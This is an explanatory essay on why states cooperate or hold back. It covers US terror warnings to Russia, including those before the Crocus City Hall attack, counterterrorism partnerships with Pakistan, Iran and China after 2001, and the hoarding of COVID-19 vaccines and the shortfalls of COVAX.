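Russia seems to have taken the private message seriously at first. The FSB announced on 7 March that it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A boy who worked in the Crocus cloakroom later recalled that managers had told staff what to do in an attack, and that the hall had brought in dogs and tightened its checks. But on 19 March Putin told FSB leaders that Western statements about possible attacks were "outright blackmail" meant to frighten and destabilise Russia. When gunmen attacked Crocus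 three days later, they met no significant resistance. Russian media reported that specialised police took more than an hour to arrive, then waited another half an hour before going in.

Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said afterwards that the American information had been "too general" to identify the attackers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American account, since a warning can be precise about the place without helping to identify the attackers.

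### Why bad relations don't stop the warnings

A country gives up little by warning a rival of an attack if it can protect its source. Saving concertgoers in Moscow doesn't strengthen the Russian army, so an American official can help without worrying much about the rivalry. The sender also loses little if the recipient does nothing. A country that sends tanks to an ally loses them if the ally then makes peace, but the United States was no worse off when the Crocus warning failed to prevent the attack, except that its own citizens in Moscow were also in danger.

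The sender may also hope for something in return. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, said in 2019 that Russia had always had working contacts with the Americans, whatever the state of political relations. He added that the FSB did not "remain in debt" to services that helped it, and gave as an example its help with the Boston investigation after the attack, according to ZAKS.ru's *Бортников рассказал о помощи американских спецслужб*.

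Investigating a suspect together is harder than sending one message, because each service has to keep answering the other. In 2011 the FBI and the FSB were both willing to write to each other about Tsarnaev, but they failed to follow through when the FBI needed the recorded call and the FSB wanted news of his travel. Longer commitments, such as Pakistan's promises to act against militants in return for American aid, required even more cooperation.

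### Why recipients doubt them

The ease of sending a warning also makes it less convincing. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are as easy to send when false as when true. Such a message proves little by itself, so the recipient has to consider why the sender might want it believed.

Putin had reasons to suspect the Americans in March 2024, since they were arming Ukraine and the embassy issued its public alert about a week before a Russian presidential election. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that after the attack, the Kremlin saw the warning as "proof" of American involvement. The same claim spread on social media, and PolitiFact rated it false. A rival that gives an accurate warning may therefore be blamed because it knew about the attack in advance.

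Vague warnings cause a different problem, because police who know only the target have to guard it until the attack comes or they decide that it won't. A more specific warning can let them arrest the attackers and stop guarding the target. The FSB could arrest the St Petersburg suspects because, in the Kremlin's words, the CIA's information "proved sufficient to find and detain" them, as Associated Press' *Putin thanks Trump for CIA tip over bomb plot* reported.

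The timing of the Crocus warning made this harder. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, the Americans named the right venue but suggested the attack could come within days, and it came 16 days later. Some American officials guessed that the Russians had relaxed when no attack came in the first few days.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly confidence could fall. Suppose Russian officials thought at first that the warning had a 50% chance of being right, and that if it was right, the attack had an 80% chance of coming within two days. Two days would then pass without an attack 20% of the time if the warning was right, and every time if it was wrong. After two such days, the chance that the warning was right would drop to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%.

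Even a 17% chance of a massacre would justify keeping guards at one concert hall, so reasonable doubt can't fully explain the weak response. The FSB also had other priorities. In the speech dismissing the warnings, Putin told its leaders that their most important work was in Ukraine. It is less clear that his disbelief affected security at the hall, because he was speaking publicly about Western statements and may have known more about the private message than he let on.

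### Do the successes stay secret?

Three of the five warnings were followed by an attack, but this may make warnings look less effective than they are, because intelligence services hide their successes. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *CIA's tip draws Putin's thanks; attack foiled, he tells Trump* (2017) points out that countries share intelligence all the time but that presidents rarely thank each other for it in public. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Helped Moscow Foil Recent Terror Plot With Intel, FSB Says* (2019) reports that in October 2019, two months before the second set of arrests in St Petersburg, Bortnikov mentioned that the Americans had recently sent information about specific people and planned attacks. He gave few details, and the tip might have stayed unknown if he hadn't brought it up.

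Failed warnings are harder to hide than successful ones. When an attack kills a hundred people, journalists ask who knew about it, and officials who sent a warning have a motive to say so. If another 20 warnings had prevented attacks and stayed secret, the failures would be 3 out of 25, or 12%, instead of 3 out of 5. Nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate the real failure rate.

Politics also affects which successes become public. The calls of 2017 and 2019 suited two presidents who wanted to show that their countries could work together. A similar tip under a less friendly American president might have brought no public thanks.

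The objection gives good reason to doubt that recipients usually ignore warnings. It is weaker against the claim that rivals send warnings despite bad relations, since secret cases would only add to the known ones. But the public also doesn't learn when a service decides not to warn a rival. The American directive requires agencies to record each decision to waive the duty to warn, but those records are internal. They might show that officials protect sources instead of warning a rival more often than the five cases suggest.

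### Warnings since 2025

Washington and Moscow have kept up the practice. In March 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe and Naryshkin held the first call between the heads of their agencies in more than two years and agreed to stay in regular contact, according to CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe and Russia's spy chief hold phone call*. Ratcliffe went to Moscow for talks in August 2026, although relations were still strained over Ukraine.

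On 31 October 2026 the American embassy announced a "credible threat of a mass casualty event" at Tsaritsyno, a palace museum and park in southern Moscow, and said it was coordinating with the Russian authorities. The park closed for the day. On 1 November the FSB thanked the Americans for their information and said it had detained a Russian teenager. IBTimes UK's *Russia's FSB Thanks US Over Alleged Moscow Park Plot* contrasts this response with Putin's in 2024 but cautions that the intelligence in the two cases may not have been comparable. On 3 November the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, played down the exchange as "standard work for intelligence services", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Lavrov Calls US Sharing Information on Possible Terror Attack 'Normal Intelligence Work'* (2026).

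The Tsaritsyno warning was probably easier to act on than the one about Crocus. The FSB said the boy had posted pictures of himself in tactical clothing on TikTok, with photographs from the park and the caption "I found a place". If the Americans learned of him from these posts, telling Russia would not have exposed a secret source, but neither government has said where the tip came from. The danger he posed is also uncertain. The FSB found air guns at his home, according to Tiền Phong's *Nga bắt giữ thiếu niên nghi khủng bố*, and nobody has independently confirmed that he planned an attack.

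Russia could help the United States against terrorists even while the two countries worked against each other elsewhere. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that Russia had given Iran information that could help it strike American warships and aircraft (cited in Fortune, 2026).

Iran is a harder test of the duty to warn, because the United States and Israel fought a war against it in 2026. The directive, which was still on the official list that April, lets American agencies withhold warnings from people who are in danger only because they are fighting. That exception does not cover Iranian civilians at a mosque or a funeral, although an agency could still withhold a warning to protect its sources.

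## Why did counterterrorism partners hold back after 2001?

Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, and for the next few months even governments that distrusted Washington gave it substantial help. Russia accepted American bases in Central Asia, Iran helped set up a new government in Afghanistan, and Pakistan publicly abandoned the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who had sheltered al-Qaeda. Ten years later, American commandos flew into Pakistan and killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Washington had not told the Pakistani government about the raid because it feared that someone there would alert him.

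### The alignment of 2001

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every country to stop the financing of terrorism. It also set up a monitoring committee and asked all governments to report within 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). In January 2002 Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council that governments' cooperation with the committee had been "unprecedented and exemplary". But a report was easy to write, and the Council's *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) only "calls upon" states to find ways of exchanging operational information faster, so a government could share very little intelligence and still comply.

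Russia took a bigger risk. In mid-September its defence minister ruled out NATO operations from Central Asia, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Ten days later Putin reversed this by offering intelligence, promising more weapons for the Afghan factions fighting the Taliban, and letting Central Asian governments open their airfields. American forces soon had bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

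Russia had its own reasons to oppose the Taliban, who had sheltered Central Asian militants, and it benefited when the Americans removed the Taliban from power. But nobody had agreed when American troops would leave their bases in Central Asia. In July 2005, Russia, China and four Central Asian governments asked for a date. Later that month, Uzbekistan told the Americans to leave, after Western governments criticised its troops for shooting hundreds of protesters. The American base in Kyrgyzstan stayed open until 2014.

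Iran almost went to war with the Taliban in 1998, after Taliban fighters killed a group of Iranian diplomats. Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who held secret talks with Iranian officials in late 2001, recalled that one of them gave him a map of Taliban positions and advised him where to strike. Crocker told the Iranians where to find an al-Qaeda organiser in the Iranian city of Mashhad, and they detained him. At a conference in Bonn that December, the Afghan factions nearly failed to agree on a government because one faction wanted too many ministries. The American envoy, James Dobbins, credited the Iranian diplomat Javad Zarif with persuading it to accept fewer.

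### Disputes about who was a terrorist

The Security Council had not defined terrorism, so governments could apply the word to their own enemies and ask for help against them. In his speech offering to help the Americans, Putin also linked international terrorism to Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic that Russia had been fighting to retake since 1999. The link had some basis, since jihadist commanders, some of them foreigners, were fighting there, and more than 330 people died after Chechen-led militants seized a school in Beslan in 2004. But the separatists also included Aslan Maskhadov, whom Chechens had elected president in 1997 and who condemned the Beslan attack. Russian forces had also killed thousands of civilians.

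Washington accepted part of the Russian view. It criticised the war less and listed three Chechen groups as terrorists in 2003. But Britain and the United States gave asylum to two of Maskhadov's envoys, whom Russia wanted to prosecute for terrorism. After Beslan, Putin asked a group of foreign visitors why they didn't invite bin Laden to Brussels or the White House for talks.

China wanted similar support over Xinjiang, its north-western region, where many of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs resent Chinese rule. In January 2002 it published a report attributing more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990 to separatists. That August the United States listed the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small Uyghur group with members in Afghanistan, as a terrorist organisation. American officials said that ETIM had planned attacks on American targets, but they also attributed all 200 attacks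 to it, although China had blamed several groups. Critics suspected that the United States had listed ETIM in return for Chinese restraint over the coming war in Iraq.

The listing did not produce much trust. The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay and concluded that most were not a threat. It then spent years looking for other countries to take them, because it feared that China would torture them. From 2017 China detained Uyghurs, probably a million or more, and called this counterterrorism.

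In 2020 the United States took ETIM off its Terrorist Exclusion List, which keeps members of listed groups out of the country. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that ETIM still existed. Yet in February 2018 American commanders had announced air strikes on training sites in Afghanistan that they said ETIM used. Both decisions seem to have depended on relations with Beijing at least as much as on evidence about the group.

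These disputes damaged practical cooperation because a government that receives a list of suspects has to work out which of them are merely the sender's political opponents. Russia and China, in turn, complained that the Americans wanted help against al-Qaeda while sheltering people they called terrorists.

### Pakistan and the price of success

Pakistan was not a rival of the United States in the way Russia was, but its rivalry with India affected almost everything it did in the campaign. It gave American forces airspace, bases and a supply route into Afghanistan, and received roughly $20 billion in aid and military reimbursements over the next decade. Meanwhile, the Taliban's leaders and their allies in the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group, operated from Pakistani territory. In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that the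 Haqqanis were a "veritable arm" of Pakistan's main intelligence service, which Pakistan denied.

Bin Laden had lived for about five years in Abbottabad, close to Pakistan's main military academy. No public evidence shows that senior officials knew he was there. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, by Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a state sponsors terrorists or merely hosts them. If only sponsors face punishment, a sponsor has good reason to pretend to be a helpless host. Pakistan blamed incompetence for bin Laden's presence, as either an innocent or a guilty government would have done.

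A partner may also prefer that the threat survives. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models this as a repeated game. In each round, the United States decides how much military aid to give, and the host government then negotiates with the terrorists, defends itself against them or goes on the offensive. Aid helps the host fight but ends once the terrorists are gone, so the host does best by containing them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The United States may keep paying even when it understands the problem, because the host might otherwise make a peace that favours the terrorists.

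Bapat tested the model on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006. American military aid to the host country lengthened a group's survival by 59%, and by 83% if the host's foreign policy was close to Washington's. These figures may be too high because Bapat had one observation for each group and used the largest amount of aid the host received during the group's existence. A group that lasts ten years is more likely to overlap with a year of high aid than one that lasts two.

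Later researchers avoided this problem by following almost 500 groups year by year from 1990 to 2013. They found that an average amount of American aid lengthened a group's life by 35% or 92%, depending on the comparison, and that British, French and German aid had similar effects. Only about 70 of the groups collapsed in that period, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Why a rival next door matters

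Boutton (2014), in *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation*, compared the effect of American aid on terrorist activity in countries with and without a rival state, such as a hostile neighbour. He used duration models, which estimate how long something takes to happen, and count models, which estimate how often it happens. Aid could reduce terrorist activity in countries without a rival, but it increased it in countries with at least one.

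Suppose, for illustration, that a terrorist group does its host government 3 units of harm a year through deaths and damage, and attracts aid worth 2 units a year. The government would be better off destroying the group. But if it also needs American weapons against a neighbour, the same aid might be worth 5 units, and the government would then gain 2 units a year from the group's survival.

*Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Boutton 2015) applies the argument to Pakistan and Yemen. Boutton thinks Pakistan was less attached to the militants' ideology than afraid of facing India without American support. The main enemies of Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, were at home. American aid to Yemen fell in 2005. Militants then escaped from prison in mysterious circumstances, Saleh gave al-Qaeda leaders an amnesty, and the group recovered. After it tried to blow up American airliners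 in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official said that "the planned attacks were a blessing for us".

Pakistan's history fits Boutton's emphasis on rivalry better than a simple wish for American money. Pakistan backed the Taliban in the 1990s, when it received little American aid, because it wanted a friendly government in Kabul. The Taliban kept their sanctuary even after the United States suspended most security aid in 2018. Pakistan also lost thousands of soldiers fighting militants who attacked Pakistan itself. It signed peace deals with militants in its tribal areas in 2004, 2005 and 2006, at the height of American support, although Bapat's model predicts that aid discourages such deals.

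Aid might also fail even when no one is protecting terrorists. Research published by the Cato Institute found that doubling American military aid raised the risk of anti-American terrorism in the recipient country by 4.4 percentage points, about 30% of the average risk. The research attributed this to corruption and the exclusion of some groups from power, which turned people against the United States. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) suggests that aid works partly as insurance, stabilising the recipient's income. If a donor pays more in a partner's bad years, when the partner can do less, it would seem to get worse results the more it paid. Ijaz's working paper on Pakistan, however, links American military aid to less violence, especially in districts near a military headquarters.

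The remedy depends on why partners held back. Boutton would pay governments for the effort they have made rather than for the amount of terrorism they suffer. This would help where a government is keeping a threat alive, but it would do little about grievances caused by corruption. Pascoe (2026), in *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism*, finds that countries that ratify UN counterterrorism treaties receive more aid, and that aid works better in those countries. He sees aid as an informal way of enforcing the treaties. However, governments that already wanted to fight terrorists may also have been more willing to ratify them.

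### Iran after the "axis of evil"

On 29 January 2002, less than two months after the Bonn conference, President George W. Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". Crocker recalled that his Iranian counterpart was furious, because the speech had embarrassed those in Tehran who favoured working with the Americans. Crocker believed a wider improvement in relations had been within reach.

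The speech probably mattered less than Crocker thought. Earlier that month, Israel had seized a ship carrying about 50 tonnes of weapons, which it and the United States said Iran was sending to the Palestinians. The Taliban had also fallen, so Iran and the United States had already achieved their most urgent common aim. The two countries also kept talking after the speech. Dobbins reported that in March 2002 Iranian officials offered to help train as many as 20,000 Afghan soldiers under American leadership, and that nobody in Washington took up the offer.

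The United States ended the talks in May 2003, after al-Qaeda bombed housing compounds in Riyadh and American officials linked the attack to al-Qaeda members in Iran. Iran was holding several of the group's leaders and was reportedly willing to exchange them for members of an armed Iranian opposition group whom American troops were guarding in Iraq, but Washington refused. The al-Qaeda members in Iran included Saif al-Adel. By 2023 American officials considered him the group's leader and said he was still there.

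### Oversight by a stronger partner

Walsh explains in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that intelligence sharing is particularly easy to cheat on. A sender can invent a report, withhold one or exaggerate the quality of its source. A recipient can pass the material to someone else. The partner may never find out, since both services hide their sources even from other parts of their own governments. A state that discovers cheating can't easily ruin the cheat's reputation, because a public accusation would reveal the secrets they had shared.

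In June 2011 American officials said that they had given Pakistan the locations of bomb factories in its tribal areas, and that the militants had left before Pakistani troops arrived. The officials suspected that someone had tipped off the militants. Pakistan denied this, and neither side could prove its case in public.

Walsh calls his solution *hierarchy*. The stronger state makes the main decisions, inspects the weaker one's intelligence work and can punish cheating without facing retaliation. In return, it offers money, protection or intelligence of its own. He expects states to accept this when sharing is valuable, cheating would be very harmful, and the oversight isn't too burdensome.

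His clearest example is West Germany after the Second World War. The United States wanted German knowledge of Soviet forces but distrusted the Gehlen Organization, an intelligence service that employed people with Nazi pasts. It therefore set the organisation's priorities, paid much of its budget, demanded accounts of the spending and had American army intelligence secretly watch it. The Germans got funding, new listening posts and eventually a national intelligence service. Britain, which the Americans trusted more, faced lighter controls.

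The weaker state also needs some protection. Walsh notes that a dominant state can provide this by relying on its partner for part of the work, which gives the partner a way to hurt the dominant state. But the stronger state may be careless even when it doesn't cheat. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of a later book by Walsh, Webb asks whether partners would share less after WikiLeaks published huge numbers of classified American documents.

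After 2001, according to Walsh, the United States subsidized local intelligence services in the Middle East and South Asia, and American officers supervised secret prisons in friendly countries. In the 1990s, by contrast, Saudi Arabia had refused to let Americans observe its interrogations. Closer supervision made it harder for partners to hide what suspects said, but it also involved the United States directly in torture.

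Walsh's remedy requires one state to control resources that the other badly needs, so equals cannot use it on each other. Russia would not let the CIA set the FSB's priorities or audit its accounts, and the CIA would not accept Russian inspectors. Even Pakistan, which needed American money, was strong enough to limit the supervision. After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the supply route to Afghanistan for seven months.

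Partners of equal power can still use the milder precautions on Walsh's list. They can share only where their interests align, specify what each will provide, and check what they receive against their own information. These precautions suit narrow exchanges, such as a warning about one attack, better than joint work in which each side relies on the other for intelligence on part of the enemy.

### What partial cooperation achieved

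The partnerships still did al-Qaeda serious damage. Pakistani forces helped capture Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, in March 2003. Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that his government had handed 369 suspects to the United States. That total overstates the results, because it included people whom the Americans later released as harmless.

The 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic is better evidence. British police had been watching a group that planned to carry liquid explosives onto at least seven flights from London. In August Pakistan arrested Rashid Rauf, the plotters' contact there, and the British arrested the others within a day or so. The arrests probably saved many hundreds of lives. Sixteen months later Rauf escaped from Pakistani custody.

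In late February 2025 Pakistan arrested Mohammad Sharifullah, a member of Islamic State's Afghan branch. The United States accused him of helping to prepare the bombing at Kabul airport in August 2021, which killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American officials said the CIA had supplied intelligence for the arrest, and Pakistan sent him to the United States within days. That June General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress that Pakistan had been a "phenomenal" partner and had captured at least five senior members of the group.

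Pakistan tended to help against militants who also threatened Pakistan. In 2005 it captured Abu Faraj al-Libbi, an al-Qaeda commander wanted there for trying to assassinate Musharraf. Sharifullah's group, Islamic State, had bombed Pakistani mosques and political rallies, so Pakistan wanted it gone as much as the Americans did. Pakistan did less against the Haqqanis because they mostly attacked targets in Afghanistan, where it expected to need friends after the Americans left.

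## Why did governments hoard COVID-19 vaccines?

In December 2020 Britain and the United States began vaccinating people against COVID-19, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. By December 2021 health workers around the world had given 9.72 billion doses. Low-income countries had received only 73 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. These countries had roughly 9% of the world's people but received less than 1% of the doses.

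Much of this gap came from *vaccine nationalism*, in which a government secures vaccines for its own population before people elsewhere who need them more. Governments signed early contracts, claimed factory output and controlled exports. Close allies did this to each other too, so hostility between countries can't be the main explanation.

### Buying vaccines before they existed

From the spring of 2020, governments signed advance purchase agreements with drug companies. Typically, a government paid part of the price early and promised to buy a certain number of doses if the vaccine worked, in return for a place near the front of the queue. By mid-December, Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2020) had counted 7.4 billion doses under contract. High-income countries had bought 3.9 billion of them, and low-income countries had bought none directly.

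| Buyer | Doses ordered per person |
|---|---|
| Canada | 10 |
| Britain | 5.7 |
| European Union | 5.4 |
| United States | 4 |
| African Union | 0.8 |

The British figure, from December 2020, comes from The BMJ's *Covid-19*. *COVID-19 Vaccine Roll-Out in South Africa and Zimbabwe* gives the others, from January 2021, as the share of the population each order would cover. The table converts them at two doses per person.

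These orders took up much of the doses that factories could make. The Economist's *Rich countries grab half of projected covid-19 vaccine supply* reported that a group of rich countries had agreed to buy about 600 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, nearly half of what the companies expected to produce by the end of 2021. Moderna committed about 80% of its doses to high-income countries, according to *Which roads lead to access?*.

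Governments that placed orders in mid-2020 didn't know which vaccines would work, so ordering ten doses per person was not necessarily greed. In *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, Shao (2024) thinks rich countries were insuring themselves against failure. He points out that COVID-19 vaccines lasted only three to six months in storage, so they were poorly suited to stockpiling. On one day in December 2020, Sanofi and GSK announced a delay of at least six months to their vaccine, and Australia cancelled its order for one developed at the University of Queensland.

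Suppose each vaccine has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. A country that orders enough for everyone from one company has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it places the same order with five companies, that chance falls to about 3%. But on average two and a half of the five vaccines will work, which leaves the country with spare doses for one and a half times its population. If the true chance of success is 80%, four will work on average, and the surplus doubles to enough for three times the population.

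*"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* concludes that all buyers, and rich countries in particular, bought too much because they overestimated the risk that vaccines would fail. Caution explains the size of the orders better than greed does, but it doesn't explain why governments were slow to give up their places in the queue once several vaccines had worked.

### Controlling what left the country

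The United States used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. American vaccine makers could use these priority orders to get scarce supplies such as filters and the plastic bags in which cells grow. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Joe Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials replied that they had not banned exports and that suppliers could export once they had filled American orders. If a supplier had nothing left after filling those orders, the policy had nearly the same effect as a ban. That June the government ended priority treatment for three vaccines that Americans weren't using.

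American factories also supplied Americans first under their contracts with the US government. Canada is one of the United States' closest allies and lies a few hours' drive from Pfizer's plant in Michigan, but it received its first Pfizer doses from Belgium.

The European Union quarrelled with Britain over the vaccine that AstraZeneca had developed with Oxford University. In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU that low output at a Belgian factory would sharply reduce its deliveries. It supplied about 30 million of the 120 million doses due by the end of March. The EU wanted the company to make up the shortage from its British plants. But Britain's contract gave it first claim on those plants' output, so it had no need for an export ban.

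On 29 January the European Commission announced that companies would need permission to export vaccines covered by EU contracts. Its first draft would have allowed controls between Ireland and Northern Ireland, a border that the Brexit agreement was meant to keep open. The British and Irish governments protested, and the Commission dropped that part within hours. In March Italy used the new rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia, which had very few infections at the time.

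The EU still exported far more than the other rich producers. By late March its factories had sent about 77 million doses abroad, including 21 million to Britain. The Commission complained that British plants had sent none back. The threat to block exports was partly an attempt to make Britain share.

India's decision to stop most vaccine exports hurt poor countries more, because much of the developing world was relying on the AstraZeneca vaccine that India's Serum Institute made under licence. India stopped the exports in late March 2021, when infections were rising fast, and resumed deliveries to the international scheme for poor countries only in late November. It is debatable whether the halt was vaccine nationalism at first, because in April and May India had one of the worst outbreaks in the world and had fully vaccinated very few people.

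### How COVAX was meant to work

The WHO and two international vaccine funds, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries' advance orders took most of the supply. COVAX would order from many manufacturers, so that every member had a share in whichever vaccines succeeded. It would distribute doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20% of its people. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

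*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021) describes two kinds of COVAX member. Richer, "self-funded" countries paid for their own doses, partly in advance, while donors paid for the poorer countries' doses. COVAX planned to buy about 950 million of its two billion doses with the richer members' money, which would also have made it a large and reliable customer from the start.

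But the rules let self-funded countries keep making their own deals, and COVAX encouraged them to treat membership as insurance in case those deals failed. Many would probably have stayed out without this permission, but they used it to bid against the scheme they had joined. A company with a limited number of doses could sell to a government that paid at once or wait for COVAX, which had raised $2 billion by the end of 2020 and needed at least $4.6 billion more.

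Each private deal by a rich member also made the next one more attractive, because it left COVAX with fewer doses to offer and made relying on COVAX alone riskier. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* notes that COVAX had no binding way to enforce its principles of fair allocation. By June 2021 high-income countries had ordered 6 billion doses and COVAX had secured 2.3 billion.

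Some rich countries that had joined COVAX as insurance took doses from it anyway. In June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month, according to the Associated Press. Britain had paid for them, and COVAX was obliged to deliver.

| Date | COVAX target or expectation | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Up to 100 million doses | 38 million |
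| End of 2021 | 2 billion | 957 million |
| End of 2023, when it closed | – | Nearly 2 billion |

The first row comes from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* and the second from *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* adds that COVAX had to reserve a fifth of those doses for high-income countries. COVAX therefore reached its original number about two years late, after most people in the world had caught the virus.

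COVAX also ran short of doses because it had depended heavily on a single Indian company. In the spring of 2021, India's export halt may have deprived it of as many doses as rich countries' contracts did. COVAX was still the main supplier for many poor countries. *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that the WHO's African region had received 625 million doses by the end of June 2022, 66% of them from COVAX. The total was 40% of what the region needed to vaccinate 70% of its people.

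### How many lives would sharing have saved?

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in each place over time. They then simulated the same year without vaccines. Using official death counts, they estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021. Many countries miss a lot of deaths, so they also used *excess deaths*, the number above what is normal for the time of year, which raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

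Both figures depend on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But frightened people would have stayed at home more, and governments would have kept restrictions longer, so the true number is probably lower. John Ioannidis and colleagues used a different method in 2025 and estimated that vaccines had saved only about 2.5 million lives by October 2024.

Watson and colleagues also estimated that reaching COVAX's target of 20% coverage in all the poorer countries it served would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and that reaching the WHO's target of 40% coverage in every country would have prevented 599,300. In low-income countries, where vaccines had prevented about 180,000 deaths, meeting the 20% target would have increased that number by 45%, and meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled it.

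These calculations add doses to the countries that fell short without taking any from rich ones, so they measure the harm caused by the shortage but provide little evidence about the effects of sharing. They also enlarge each country's vaccination campaign but keep its timetable, so a country that began in the autumn still begins then, often after its worst wave.

In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) simulated several ways of sharing doses among 152 countries, keeping the world's 2021 supply fixed. In the most generous version, all countries pooled their doses from January and divided them according to how many unvaccinated people each had. This prevented 1.3 million deaths, assuming nobody changed their behaviour. Deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries and rose by 22% in high-income ones.

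If the countries sharing doses had also kept restrictions for longer, the worldwide death rate would have fallen from 133 to 84 per 100,000, almost three times the reduction from sharing alone. Timing mattered a great deal with or without the longer restrictions. If rich countries had vaccinated everyone over 40 before sharing any doses, most of the benefit would have disappeared, because the virus would already have spread through much of the poorer world.

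The weakest part of this model is probably its treatment of new variants. Moore and colleagues observed that more contagious variants had appeared as total infections rose, and they assumed that fewer infections would have delayed those variants. In their best scenario, the Delta variant doesn't arise in 2021. But scientists later found Delta in samples taken in India in late 2020, before anyone there had been vaccinated outside a trial. Sharing vaccines might have slowed Delta's spread, but it would have come too late to prevent the variant from appearing. The model also assumes that every country could deliver the doses it received and find people willing to take them.

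### Would hoarding have come back to hurt the hoarders?

Campaigners for sharing vaccines often said that nobody was safe until everyone was safe, because unchecked infection in poor countries would produce variants that could get past rich countries' vaccines. *Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2* (Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument with a model of two regions, one of which controls the vaccine and decides what fraction to give away. In the model, immunity fades, infected people travel, and heavy infection in either region can make the virus more contagious in both.

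When the two regions were alike, sharing vaccines never increased total infections in the long run and usually reduced them. The researchers then assumed that the virus spread 20% faster in the region without vaccine. When they ignored travel and new variants, keeping every dose worked extremely well for the rich region. When they included both, hoarding lost most of its advantage, because infections and more contagious strains arrived from the other region.

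The rich region still had slightly more cases over five years when it gave away half the vaccine than when it kept everything. As an exception, hoarding produces fewer variants if vaccinated people whose immunity has faded are the main source of new variants and the virus spreads faster in the poor region, but it also leads to many more severe cases there. Wagner and colleagues leave out differences in age and people's reluctance to be vaccinated, and they describe their treatment of evolution as the simplest possible.

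Governments therefore had a self-interested reason to share vaccines, but it was fairly weak, at least if they considered only their own infections over the next few years. There was a much stronger case for sharing to save lives overall.

### Why allies hoarded too

In the first section's example of scarce means, sharing was better than taking everything because infection was certain to return from the unprotected neighbour, which reduced the value of taking everything by 3. If the government thinks the chance of return is only 50%, taking everything is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average, against 2 for sharing. Hoarding is the better choice whenever that chance is below two-thirds.

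Delayed benefits, like doubtful ones, give a government less reason to share vaccine. Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution*, modelled a country that makes vaccine and wants to minimise its own infections, including later ones from new variants. If the country discounts future infections by 1% a year, an infection three years away counts almost as much as one today, and the country does best by giving away about 30% of its doses. At 20% a year, the later infection counts for only a little over half as much, and the country does best by keeping all its doses.

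A minister facing an election might well discount more steeply than that. Domestic vaccination brought visible benefits within weeks, such as emptier hospitals and reopened schools, but nobody could point to a variant that donating doses had prevented in another country. Freedman and colleagues also find that the size of this hidden benefit depends a lot on how contagious the virus is. With a fairly contagious virus, sharing 40% of the doses reduced the chance that a dangerous variant would emerge only from 40% to 37%. With a less contagious one, equitable sharing reduced it from 18% to 2%. The model treats all infections as equally harmful and assumes that governments understand the science perfectly, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect.

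The reasons for hoarding applied to allies as well as rivals. A dose sent to Canada left one fewer for Americans, just as a dose sent to China would have. A government might have cared more about deaths in an allied country, but with its own hospitals full, that concern evidently wasn't enough to prevent hoarding.

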